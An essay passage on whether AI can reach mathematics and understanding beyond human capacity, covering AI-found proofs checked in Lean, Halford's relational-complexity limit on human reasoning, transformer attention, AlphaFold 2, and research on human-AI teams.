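Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a person would need 25 eight-hour days to read Anthropic's version and 153 to read OpenAI's. Lean checks the proofs automatically, so nobody has to read every line.

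Lean can't check whether the theorem in its files is the one people had in mind, a problem Gasarch raises in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Somebody still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but this is a much smaller job than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes one release in which checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

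Writing formal proofs used to be slow, too. Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes earlier projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before an AI could fill in and verify the details of one of his informal proofs. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had not imagined AI would also find the proofs within five years.

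### How quickly people could follow

People understood some of these proofs within days. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis is dated October 25. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve puzzles made of many yes-or-no conditions must grow exponentially with the number of variables. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was easier to follow but gave a somewhat weaker result. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and accepted the result without checking it himself.

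The proof of the unique games conjecture was harder to read. The conjecture is, roughly, that even approximate answers to many optimization problems are hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. On the night OpenAI released one, she told her husband, Scott Aaronson, that it was impossible to read without AI help. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state one part clearly. To do so, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She called a central construction "some alien craziness". Fortnow later asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

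VP ≠ VNP falls somewhere in between. Within a day, Fortnow could describe the structure of Anthropic's proof, which splits the problem into two cases. It handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, called "the oldest trick in the book". But Aaronson prefaced his own account with "From what little I understand so far". Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that two days after the release no mathematician had checked the whole proof by hand, and that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the proof went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Some of its ingredients were old, but in 47 years nobody had combined them this way.

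A few weeks is too short to show that a proof is beyond people, since many human proofs have taken longer to understand. Even when people understand a proof quickly, they might not have been able to with older tools alone, since Moshkovitz and Fortnow both used AI to make a proof readable.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is easier to examine because it fits in three lines. On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find it, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch space near each point. The conjecture said that if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas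 can reverse the process, so no two points can end up in the same place. The AI's formulas turn (x, y, z) into (u, v, w):

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check v and w in a few minutes, and the determinant given more time.

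But the formulas don't show how anyone might have found them or why they work. In a blog post quoted in *Brute intelligence*, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example "appears like a massive miracle". Noahpinion mentions that Tao then turned to AI for help in understanding it. In his conversation with ChatGPT, he kept proposing simplifications and looking for a simpler fact that would explain the result. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later found simple properties that explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the numbers multiplying those combinations.

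### Checking, finding and understanding

Someone on Chollet's side could argue that this supports the case for tools, since a proof that people can check extends human thought. Lean is a tool too, and its first version dates from 2013, long before AI could do research mathematics. Once Lean has certified a theorem, mathematicians can build on it as they would on any lemma whose proof they have forgotten. They have always used some results they don't fully understand. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a major result in his own field, and that sometimes one has to trust the authors and other readers.

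This is a good reason to think AI mathematics can be useful to people who don't understand it. But being able to check a result doesn't mean being able to find it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* illustrates the difference with prime factors. Confirming that 59 × 509 is 30,031 takes one multiplication. Starting from 30,031 and trying the primes in order, a person needs 17 divisions to find the first factor. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, while online encryption relies on the search being hard. Similarly, people can use Lean to certify a theorem they had failed to prove for 47 years, but that doesn't give them a way to find the next one.

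A person can also check a proof without understanding it. When Fortnow was a graduate student in 1985, his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a difficult handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. Sipser then asked him for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He says he didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

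Software has the same problem. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) responds to complaints that OpenAI's proofs provide no insight by drawing on his earlier research into how programmers understand code, which studied what they said aloud while maintaining software. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because a person can run a program without knowing what its parts are for, but must know this to change it safely. Likewise, someone who has only a certificate can use the theorem but can't adapt the proof, while a mathematician who understands the proof can tell which assumptions she could weaken and where else its ideas might work.

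People can also understand a proof they would not have found. On the day Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points. They credited AI with all the main ideas. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

So far, AI's clearest lead in mathematics is in finding proofs. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, this lead could be only in speed. But a finished proof is a poor guide to how hard it was to find, because it lists the steps that worked and leaves out the many others somebody could have tried. Choosing which steps to try may require seeing how the many parts of a problem affect one another, even when the proof divides into 73,000 lines.

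## Thinking that must hold many relations at once

Proofs divide neatly into lemmas, but other problems are hard to divide from the start. Suppose that five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is tomorrow? Everyone knows the days of the week, and no number in the puzzle is larger than five, yet many people find it annoyingly hard. "Five days after" is no use to them until they know where to start counting, and that depends on what day it is today, which they are trying to find out. (Tomorrow is Wednesday.)

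Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, took the puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. They argue that the limit on human thought should be measured by relational complexity, the number of variables someone must relate in a single step, and not by the number of items a person can store. Adding 79 and 86 in the head involves both relating and storing. To get the 5 in the units column, a person has to relate 9 and 6, because neither number gives the answer alone. They then have to store the 5 while working on the tens.

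The theory ranks relations by how many things they connect.

| Relation | Variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Fido is a dog |
| Binary | 2 | A whale is bigger than a dolphin |
| Ternary | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Quaternary | 4 | 1/2 = 3/6 |

Halford and colleagues also describe someone choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money they have, the relation is binary. If they also spend more on important occasions, but only when they can afford to, it is ternary. If hunger also makes them extravagant, unless they are really poor, it is quaternary. Each new factor changes how much the others matter, so the person can't consider them one at a time.

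Halford and colleagues estimate from earlier studies of memory and visual scanning that people can relate about four variables in one step. They call this a soft limit because the studies gave a range of values. The limit applies to deliberate reasoning. Vision handles far more at once, but only for the input it is specialized for, and people cannot redirect it to tasks such as algebra.

### Chunking and segmentation

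Halford and colleagues describe two ways people cope with more than four variables. One is chunking, which packs several items into a single unit. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver reads it as one position of a needle. Acceleration then relates two speeds and a time, and force relates a mass and an acceleration. A physicist can build each concept on earlier ones in this way without ever relating more than four things at once. But chunking hides the relations inside the chunk. A needle pointing to 60 doesn't show how the speed would change if the distance doubled and the time halved. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk into distance and time.

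The other way is segmentation, which divides a task into steps and does them one at a time, as in multiplication on paper. Someone has to understand enough of the problem's structure to plan the steps, and in the puzzle about Friday, the planning is the hard part. If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day x, the puzzle becomes x − 1 − 2 + 5 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. Most people who can't solve the puzzle in their heads could solve the equation once someone else had found it.

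Some relations lose information when they are split. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Two lists can record all of this, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list has to show soccer in both places, so anyone who combines the lists will conclude that John played soccer at the school, which he didn't. Avoiding this error requires recording the person, game and place together.

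If every variable interacts with every other, a chunk hides relations that the next step needs, and a step that deals with only some of the variables gives a result that may not hold once the others are included. People then tend to solve an easier problem instead. In a 2005 University of Queensland press release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something out, and so make the wrong decision.

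But someone with a notebook can sometimes handle many interacting variables. For example, a lamp might have twenty switches and light only when an odd number of them are up. An engineer who doesn't know the rule flips the switches at random and studies them in groups. If she leaves even one switch out of a group, she finds no pattern, because the missing switch reverses the result half the time. Once she knows the rule, she can walk along the row and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. She can also chunk the first ten switches as "odd" or "even" without losing any information she needs to predict the lamp.

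So the interaction makes this rule hard to find by studying parts, though it is easy to use. A rule that could only be stated by listing every case would be hard to use as well. If somebody had wired the lamp arbitrarily, the engineer would need a table with a line for each of the switches' 1,048,576 settings.

### The bar-chart experiment

This limit is hard to measure because people chunk whenever they can. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, got around this by using statistical interactions between invented variables. If people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen 4, then freshness adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 for carrot. This is a two-way interaction, since the effect of freshness depends on the flavor. If that dependence itself differs between iced and plain cakes, the interaction is three-way.

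The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. For each problem, they saw bar charts and an incomplete description, and chose the wording that matched the charts. The interactions involved between two and five variables, each with two values. To keep the amount of material equal, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of separate two-way interactions. Both took eight bars, so the main difference was how many variables the participants had to consider together.

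Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell as well, and *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are the limit. (The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable too, so it would class a three-way interaction as a quaternary relation. The two fours are not quite the same.)

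This result supports Towell's objection to notebooks. The participants had all the data in front of them and were used to reading such charts, but they still failed to see how five variables worked together, so their difficulty was not mainly a lack of storage.

A pencil and a formula would have helped them a great deal, though. Five variables with two values each make 32 bars. Subtracting the bars in pairs leaves 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs leaves 8, and after 31 subtractions in all, one number is left, which measures the five-way interaction. Each step involves only two numbers. They could have reached the right answer this way, even if they had no feel for what it meant. The experiment shows a limit on how much people can grasp at once, but people with tools can calculate well beyond that limit if someone has worked out the procedure.

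### Objections to the theory

In one of the commentaries published with Halford and colleagues' 1998 paper, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes". If people do well on a task with six variables, a defender of the theory can always say that they must have chunked some of the variables.

In their reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues argue that people cannot consider interacting variables one at a time, and that this principle limits what a defender can claim. Given a model of how people do a task, researchers can count the variables in its hardest step before testing anyone, and Halford's group lists tasks whose difficulty it had predicted this way. This defense is reasonable, but it makes every prediction depend on having the right model of what people do in their heads.

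Margaret Chalmers (not the philosopher discussed earlier) and Brendan McGonigle think the theory needlessly overstates the load on the mind. Seven-year-olds can put eight objects in order of size. They say the theory implies that this requires holding a relation among eight things in mind, which would be too much for any adult. Halford and colleagues reply that the load depends on the hardest single step. A child who knows that A is bigger than both B and C needs only to compare B with C to put all three in order, and can then add the other objects in the same way. This exchange is encouraging for Chollet's side, because a task that seems to involve eight things at once needs only three at a time.

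Cowan asked whether the limit is one of speed. A brain may hold few items because it has little room for them, or because each one fades before the brain can refresh it. If speed is the limit, a faster brain could also relate more things at once, and the line between thinking faster and thinking differently would be less clear than it looks. But Cowan's experiments suggest that holding more items sometimes slows the brain down. Young children paused longer between words when they had to recall longer lists.

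Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann raised the objection that matters most for cognitive extension. They showed children two sets of three objects, each arranged from large to small, and hid a sticker under one object in the first set. The child had to find another sticker under the object in the same position in the second set. The researchers shifted the sizes so that the object that looked most similar was the wrong one. Three-year-olds chose correctly 43 percent of the time and five-year-olds 82 percent. But when the researchers taught three-year-olds words for the relations, the children improved in a half-hour session by about as much as they normally would in two years.

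Words are tools, and here they made possible what had seemed to require a more developed brain. This doesn't show that new words would let adults grasp a seven-way interaction, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming people's failures on a fixed capacity. They might only need a better way to describe the problem.

### Pairs and subsets

As a machine relates more items, its work grows at a rate that depends on which relations it must track. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The number of groups of two or more items is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which grows much faster.

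| Items | Pairs | Groupings of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

In an online discussion of working memory, one commenter estimated how many items even an enormous machine could relate at once. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, the output of a star like the sun could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Suppose the machine uses one erasure per second for each pair or subset it tracks. If it tracks only pairs, it can handle roughly the square root of 10⁴⁷ items, or somewhat more than 10²³. If it tracks every subset, it can handle only about 157 items, because 157 items have 2¹⁵⁷ subsets, or about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷.

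Each further item doubles the number of subsets, so a billion more stars would add only about 30 items. The commenter expected a superintelligence to find clever ways to divide problems into parts, much as an economy divides decisions among companies. But it might still run short of working memory on problems whose parts depend heavily on one another.

This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could hold everything in mind at once, but a weak one to the idea that it could hold more than people can. A computer that does a quadrillion operations per second could visit every subset of 50 items in about a second, and 50 is more than ten times the limit that Halford and colleagues propose for people. In their own model of how a brain might represent relations, the number of units also grows exponentially. If the model represents each element by a list of n numbers, a relation among k things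 takes n^(k+1) units. With lists of ten numbers, that is 1,000 units for a binary relation, 100,000 for a quaternary one and 100 million for one with seven variables, which is still few enough to store on a phone.

Data may run out before computing power does. To learn an arbitrary rule about 50 yes-or-no variables, a machine would have to see all 2⁵⁰ cases, since no case could be inferred from the others. An AI can therefore have an advantage only on problems with some structure to find. If the structure is simple, people may find it too, so the interesting problems are those with structure too complex for people to find but simple enough for an AI to learn.

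### What attention compares

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that compares vast numbers of token pairs using an operation called attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, from which it computes three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query by each earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, then adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

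Suppose the network is updating "it" in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", and the scores are 2 for "trophy", 1 for "suitcase" and 0 for "fit", ignoring the other words. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The new representation of "it" now contains much of "trophy", which is roughly what a reader needs to know what was too big.

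A text of 100,000 tokens contains about five billion pairs. The basic form of the network compares all of them in every layer, with many separate sets of queries and keys, though some newer designs skip most of the comparisons to save time. No person could make anywhere near this many comparisons. But working memory is more than the number of things a mind can compare, so this ability alone doesn't show that AI can think what humans with tools cannot.

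But each attention score depends on only two tokens, and comparing pairs would never reveal how the twenty switches control the lamp. Attention also blends information from different tokens, and Halford and colleagues explain how blending can lose a relation. Suppose a network stores "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Wendy" by adding up who loves and who is loved. The total shows that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved, but it no longer shows who loves whom. In their model, adding lists of numbers is one way to form a chunk, and a chunk hides the relations inside it.

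Transformers have ways around this. They mark each token's position, and calculations between the rounds of attention can combine the information those rounds gathered. The next layer compares representations that already contain information about several tokens, so a relation among many things can build up from layer to layer. A model can also write out intermediate results and read them back, as people do on paper. Its number of layers and what it learned in training limit how much it can relate without writing anything down, and that amount can't be determined from the design alone.

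Researchers could measure how many relations a model can hold at once with something like the bar-chart experiment. They would ask the model about interactions among five, six or ten invented variables and find the point where its answers are no better than guesses. They would also have to stop it writing out the subtractions, because otherwise the test would mostly measure how well it uses written working.

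### SuperARC

AI scored very low on a 2026 test with a similar aim. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues asked language models for formulas that would reproduce short strings of zeros and ones. They regard compression as a sign of comprehension, since anyone who can replace a long string with a short rule has learned something about it. They gave full credit only for a correct formula that did more than copy the string. A formula that only listed the positions of the ones, such as "positions 2 and 5" for 01001, earned at most a tenth of the credit, and a copy earned at most a hundredth. The score also depended on how well the formula compressed the string.

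| System | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | All correct, but only lists of positions | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% real formulas, 14% lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | All copies | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude-4.5, Grok-4.1 | All wrong | 0 |
| The researchers' own method | All real formulas | 1 |

The newest models in the table date from late 2025, about a year ago, and ChatGPT-4.5 is nearly two years old. All have more capable successors. The researchers' own method scored 1 by design, because they used it to estimate how complex the strings were. The zeros are also hard to interpret. Gemini-3-Pro would have scored higher by copying out each string, which it can surely do, so its score may reflect how it approached the task as well as what it could do.

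The models scored considerably higher on sequences of whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to memory because the models had probably seen many such sequences in training. Hector Zenil, the study's senior author, says in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* that the results show advanced chatbots can fail at basic abstraction and prediction.

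The test results may well show that about those models, but they are little evidence of whether AI can relate more things than people can. Finding a short program for a string of digits is a different task from judging the effects that many variables have on one another, and the comparison includes no human scores. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't expect people to do well on such tests either, though they think people could in principle solve them.

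The emphasis on compression does, however, help describe what lies between a simple law and chaos. Newton's laws of motion fit on a postcard and predict an enormous number of observations. Pure noise has no description shorter than itself. In between, there could be patterns whose shortest description is a billion numbers long, far too long for a textbook but much shorter than the data it predicts.

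### Cloud laws and bigger brains

Smith's cloud laws are patterns of this sort. Technology could exploit them even though no one person could intuit or explain them. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles by which people put meaning into words, but made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, even though nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suggests that economics, politics, turbulence and plasmas may have similar laws.

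Language shows that such patterns exist, but it is an odd example of something beyond human minds. People spoke fluently long before anyone built a language model, so they have learned the pattern even though they can't write it down. This supports the part of Smith's definition about explaining and counts against the part about intuition. Plasma would be a better example, since people don't learn its patterns growing up, but the existence of a cloud law for plasma is still a guess.

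Another of Smith's examples counts against his argument that groups can pool only what their members can explain. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including the people who work there. The skill is made up of countless small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom don't realize they are using them. If that is right, an organization can exploit a pattern that no member understands or can explain. Doing so may take decades of trial and error, and Smith expects AI to do the same thing much faster, which would be an advantage only in speed.

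In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram, who created the programming system Mathematica, asks a related question about size. He starts from computational irreducibility. Many systems, including some with very simple rules, have no general shortcut for predicting what they will do, so the only way to find out is to run them step by step. No brain of any size can get around this. But Wolfram argues that every such system also contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features regular enough to predict without running every step. Science progresses by finding these pockets, and a bigger brain could keep more of them in mind.

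On this view, a cloud law is a pocket of reducibility that is too large for a human brain. Wolfram notes that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while an artificial network can easily contain millions of clusters of activity that resemble concepts, most of which have no name. It is an open question whether those concepts would be useful to anyone else or only at one place in one network. Wolfram also finds that most of the very abstract ideas he has learned do not feel different in structure once he understands them. If the same is true of a bigger brain's ideas, people might be able to learn them one at a time, even if they couldn't hold as many in mind at once.

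One of Wolfram's examples is the quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. People can fly helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters until digital flight controllers made most of the adjustments, because there were too many for an unaided brain to make at once. All four rotors affect the drone's height and tilt, so a pilot couldn't control it by setting each one separately. Engineers got around this by working with the total thrust, the difference between left and right, the difference between front and back, and the difference between the rotors that spin one way and those that spin the other. With these four quantities, the pilot can raise the drone or tilt it almost independently, and a cheap chip works out the rotor speeds.

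The engineers found a description of the four rotors in which the interactions mostly disappear, though the rotors still interact as much as before. The odd-or-even rule did the same for the switches. Whether a problem requires holding many relations at once therefore always depends on how it is described, and someone may later find a better description. Anyone who believes in cloud laws must also believe that some important problems have no such description, or at least that people would take far too long to find one.

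A modest increase in capacity might matter a great deal. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that human thought became different in kind from that of other primates through a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts, rather than through a special faculty for language or for reasoning about others. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only the children, aged three or four, managed all three.

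Halford and colleagues rank species similarly, crediting some monkeys with unary relations and chimpanzees with binary ones, though the chimpanzees first needed extensive training with symbols. If two more variables per step separate a chimpanzee from an adult human, a mind that could handle ten might differ from people at least as much. Or the benefits might level off, because most of the world's useful structure can be broken into relations among four things or fewer. In their reply to critics, Halford and colleagues call the abilities of a system that could relate seven variables "quite unexplored territory", and Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence comes from animals with less capacity than humans.

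### Has AI understood protein folding?

Protein structure, Towell's main example, is the best real case for testing these ideas. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a shape, and much of its function depends on that shape. Amino acids far apart on the chain may end up touching. A chain of 300 has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and moving one part can affect many others. Biologists with computers tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain, with limited success.

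AlphaFold 2 changed this in 2020, in a contest whose organizers kept the laboratory results secret until the predictions were in. Many of the protein structures it predicted were accurate to about the width of an atom. It also did well on some proteins unlike any whose structure was already known, so it was not just copying known structures.

AlphaFold 2's design suggests that it works out how hundreds of amino acids fit together through many small corrections, rather than in a single act of thought. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If a change at one position usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch. Biologists had discovered this clue themselves and were already using statistical software to look for such pairs. AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for each pair of positions and corrects the entries by considering three positions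 at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, then A can't be very far from C. The program repeats these corrections through dozens of layers until the entries are consistent with a single shape.

No single correction has to relate all 300 positions. The program combines a huge number of small comparisons, which looks more like segmentation than a mind that holds everything at once. People lacked a way to find the right comparisons and weigh them against one another. Training produced these weights, tens of millions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

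One test of whether AlphaFold 2 grasps these relations is how it handles a change to the protein. Somebody who understood folding should be able to tell when replacing one amino acid will make a protein unfold, but AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape after such a replacement. It is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Both weaknesses suggest that it learned what families of stable proteins look like, and much less about the forces that hold a particular protein together. Later systems may do better, but accurate predictions alone don't show which of the two a system has learned.

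AlphaFold 2 would not meet Vlerick and Boudry's standard for understanding, which requires a connected web of accurate beliefs in a form that people can read. Smith requires only that the pattern can be put to use, and by that standard AlphaFold 2 succeeded where teams of scientists with older tools had not. Its success shows a real gap between what it and those teams could predict. It is much weaker evidence that AI can relate more things in one step than people can, because a person could do any of the program's individual calculations with a pencil. People didn't know which calculations to do, and no team could have finished them by hand even if they had known.

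## Whether AI can itself be the human extension

Biologists now routinely use AlphaFold to predict protein structures that their predecessors couldn't. Perhaps AI is simply the next tool after paper and computers, and there is no gap between AI and people who have AI. However, premise 5 of the argument is that people cannot make up the difference by using AI as one of their tools. *GPT is all you need* instead proposes that general intelligence could consist of people and AI in continuous partnership, with human minds as "irreplaceable components".

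Whether people can close the gap with AI depends on what they do besides passing on its answers. In one sense, a person and an AI together can't fall behind the AI alone, because the person can always give it a question and report the answer. But that doesn't make the person as capable as the AI, just as being able to telephone a physicist doesn't make someone as good as a physicist.

### AI extenders

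Hernández-Orallo and Vold call AI that works as part of a person's thinking an "AI extender". It differs from a notebook because it does some of the thinking itself, and from an autonomous system because it doesn't carry out the task on its own. They distinguish four relations between a person and an AI:

- **Extension.** The person does the task, and the AI is part of how they think about it.
- **Collaboration.** The person and the AI both work on the task, but the AI isn't designed to change how the person thinks.
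- **Replacement.** The AI does the task instead.
- **Internalization.** The person learns a method from the AI and no longer needs it.

Translation can involve several of these. A program that translates a whole text in one go replaces the translator. If she studies the result and picks up elegant turns of phrase, she has internalized something. If she works with the program every day, learns where it often fails and corrects sentences that make no sense, it extends her. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected that someone who knew even a little of both languages and a program would together do much better than either would alone. They wrote this in 2019, when machine translations still contained many mistakes that such a person could notice. The benefit shrinks as mistakes become rarer or harder for her to spot.

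People need to learn only how to operate an extender, much as they can drive a car without knowing how its engine works. This makes extenders powerful, but having one doesn't guarantee understanding. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think AI could find categories that people would never have found, and explain them well enough for people to use them in their reasoning without fully internalizing them. They expect that as AI becomes more powerful, people will be unable to internalize many of its concepts.

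Their definition also leaves out much of today's AI. An agent that works on a software project for hours and chooses its own steps would count as a collaborator or a replacement rather than an extension of the person who started it, however useful it is to that person.

### Clark's case for AI as part of the mind

Andy Clark, who argued with David Chalmers that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, expects people to routinely extend their minds with personalized AI. In an interview on Downes.ca, he says the brain must know what is stored outside it, roughly how reliable that information is, how to combine it with other knowledge, and how to get it when needed. He counts anything that meets these conditions as part of the person's mind.

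Margondai, Rader and colleagues object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas people should check what a language model tells them. They conclude that a model someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". But Clark's conditions in the interview are looser than the original ones and require only a rough idea of how reliable the source is, so somebody who knew which of a model's answers to trust could meet them without trusting every answer.

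The evidence suggests that people often don't know this. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent, and experience only partly protected them. In another, recruiters with a good AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. A different group of radiologists made the opposite mistake, giving an AI's predictions too little weight, and so gained nothing from them on average.

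People may not notice whether an AI is helping them. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish their work when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment suggests that people's feeling that an AI extends their abilities is poor evidence that it does.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, want designers to treat AI as part of the self, with people setting goals and making value judgments while AI finds patterns in large amounts of data. But they also warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people stop judging for themselves what to believe. *The extended hollowed mind* explains why comparing AI to a calculator can mislead. A calculator carries out a procedure, but its user still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer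 means. A language model can also weigh the evidence and build the argument, so its user may have nothing left to do but agree.

The better an AI becomes, the more sensible it is to trust it automatically. Clark and Chalmers originally required automatic trust for a tool to count as part of someone's mind, so an AI could meet their standard just as the person using it stopped contributing anything. Deciding what counts as part of the mind therefore can't settle premise 5.

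It also matters who starts and steers the work. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a chatbot they built, "Digital Andy", which answers questions about Clark's philosophy using passages from 58 of his publications. A separate program finds the passages and gives them to the language model. They conclude that the model does not have an extended mind, because it never starts the search itself, as Otto does when he opens his notebook. They also ask why the program should count as part of the model's thinking, when the model could equally count as part of the program's.

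We can also ask whether a person is an extension of an AI. If an AI agent runs a research project and asks a scientist to approve its plans once a day, the scientist looks more like an extension of the AI than the reverse. Many cases will fall in between. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduced the word "midtended" for work partly intended by a person and partly produced by an AI. For example, a writer might begin a sentence and accept the AI's ending.

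### What people and AI achieve together

The main evidence on human and AI teams comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

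People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which one was better. People and AI together outperformed both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Three of the tasks show how this happens. The first two come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Margondai and colleagues report the third, a trial in which doctors worked through medical cases with or without GPT-4.

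| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning by doctors | 74% | 92% | 76% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 photographs. With the reviews, they would have scored 73 percent by accepting every answer the AI gave. A review is either genuine or fake, so each time people overruled the AI, they either corrected a mistake or made a new one. For example, if they overruled it on 20 of 100 reviews, correcting 8 mistakes and adding 12, their score would fall from 73 to 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people add least where the AI is furthest ahead, which is where premise 5 matters most.

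Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI, but generative AI has not changed the pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the most unusual ones brings it to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes, since people checked only small samples of their work.

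Some of the shortfall probably comes from how the experiments organized the work. In more than 95 percent of the cases in the 2024 review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better, though they may have differed in other ways. So people who now do worse than the AI alone might do better if the work were divided sensibly. But if a team beats an AI because the person does the parts that the AI does badly, that doesn't show that the person can follow the parts that the AI does well.

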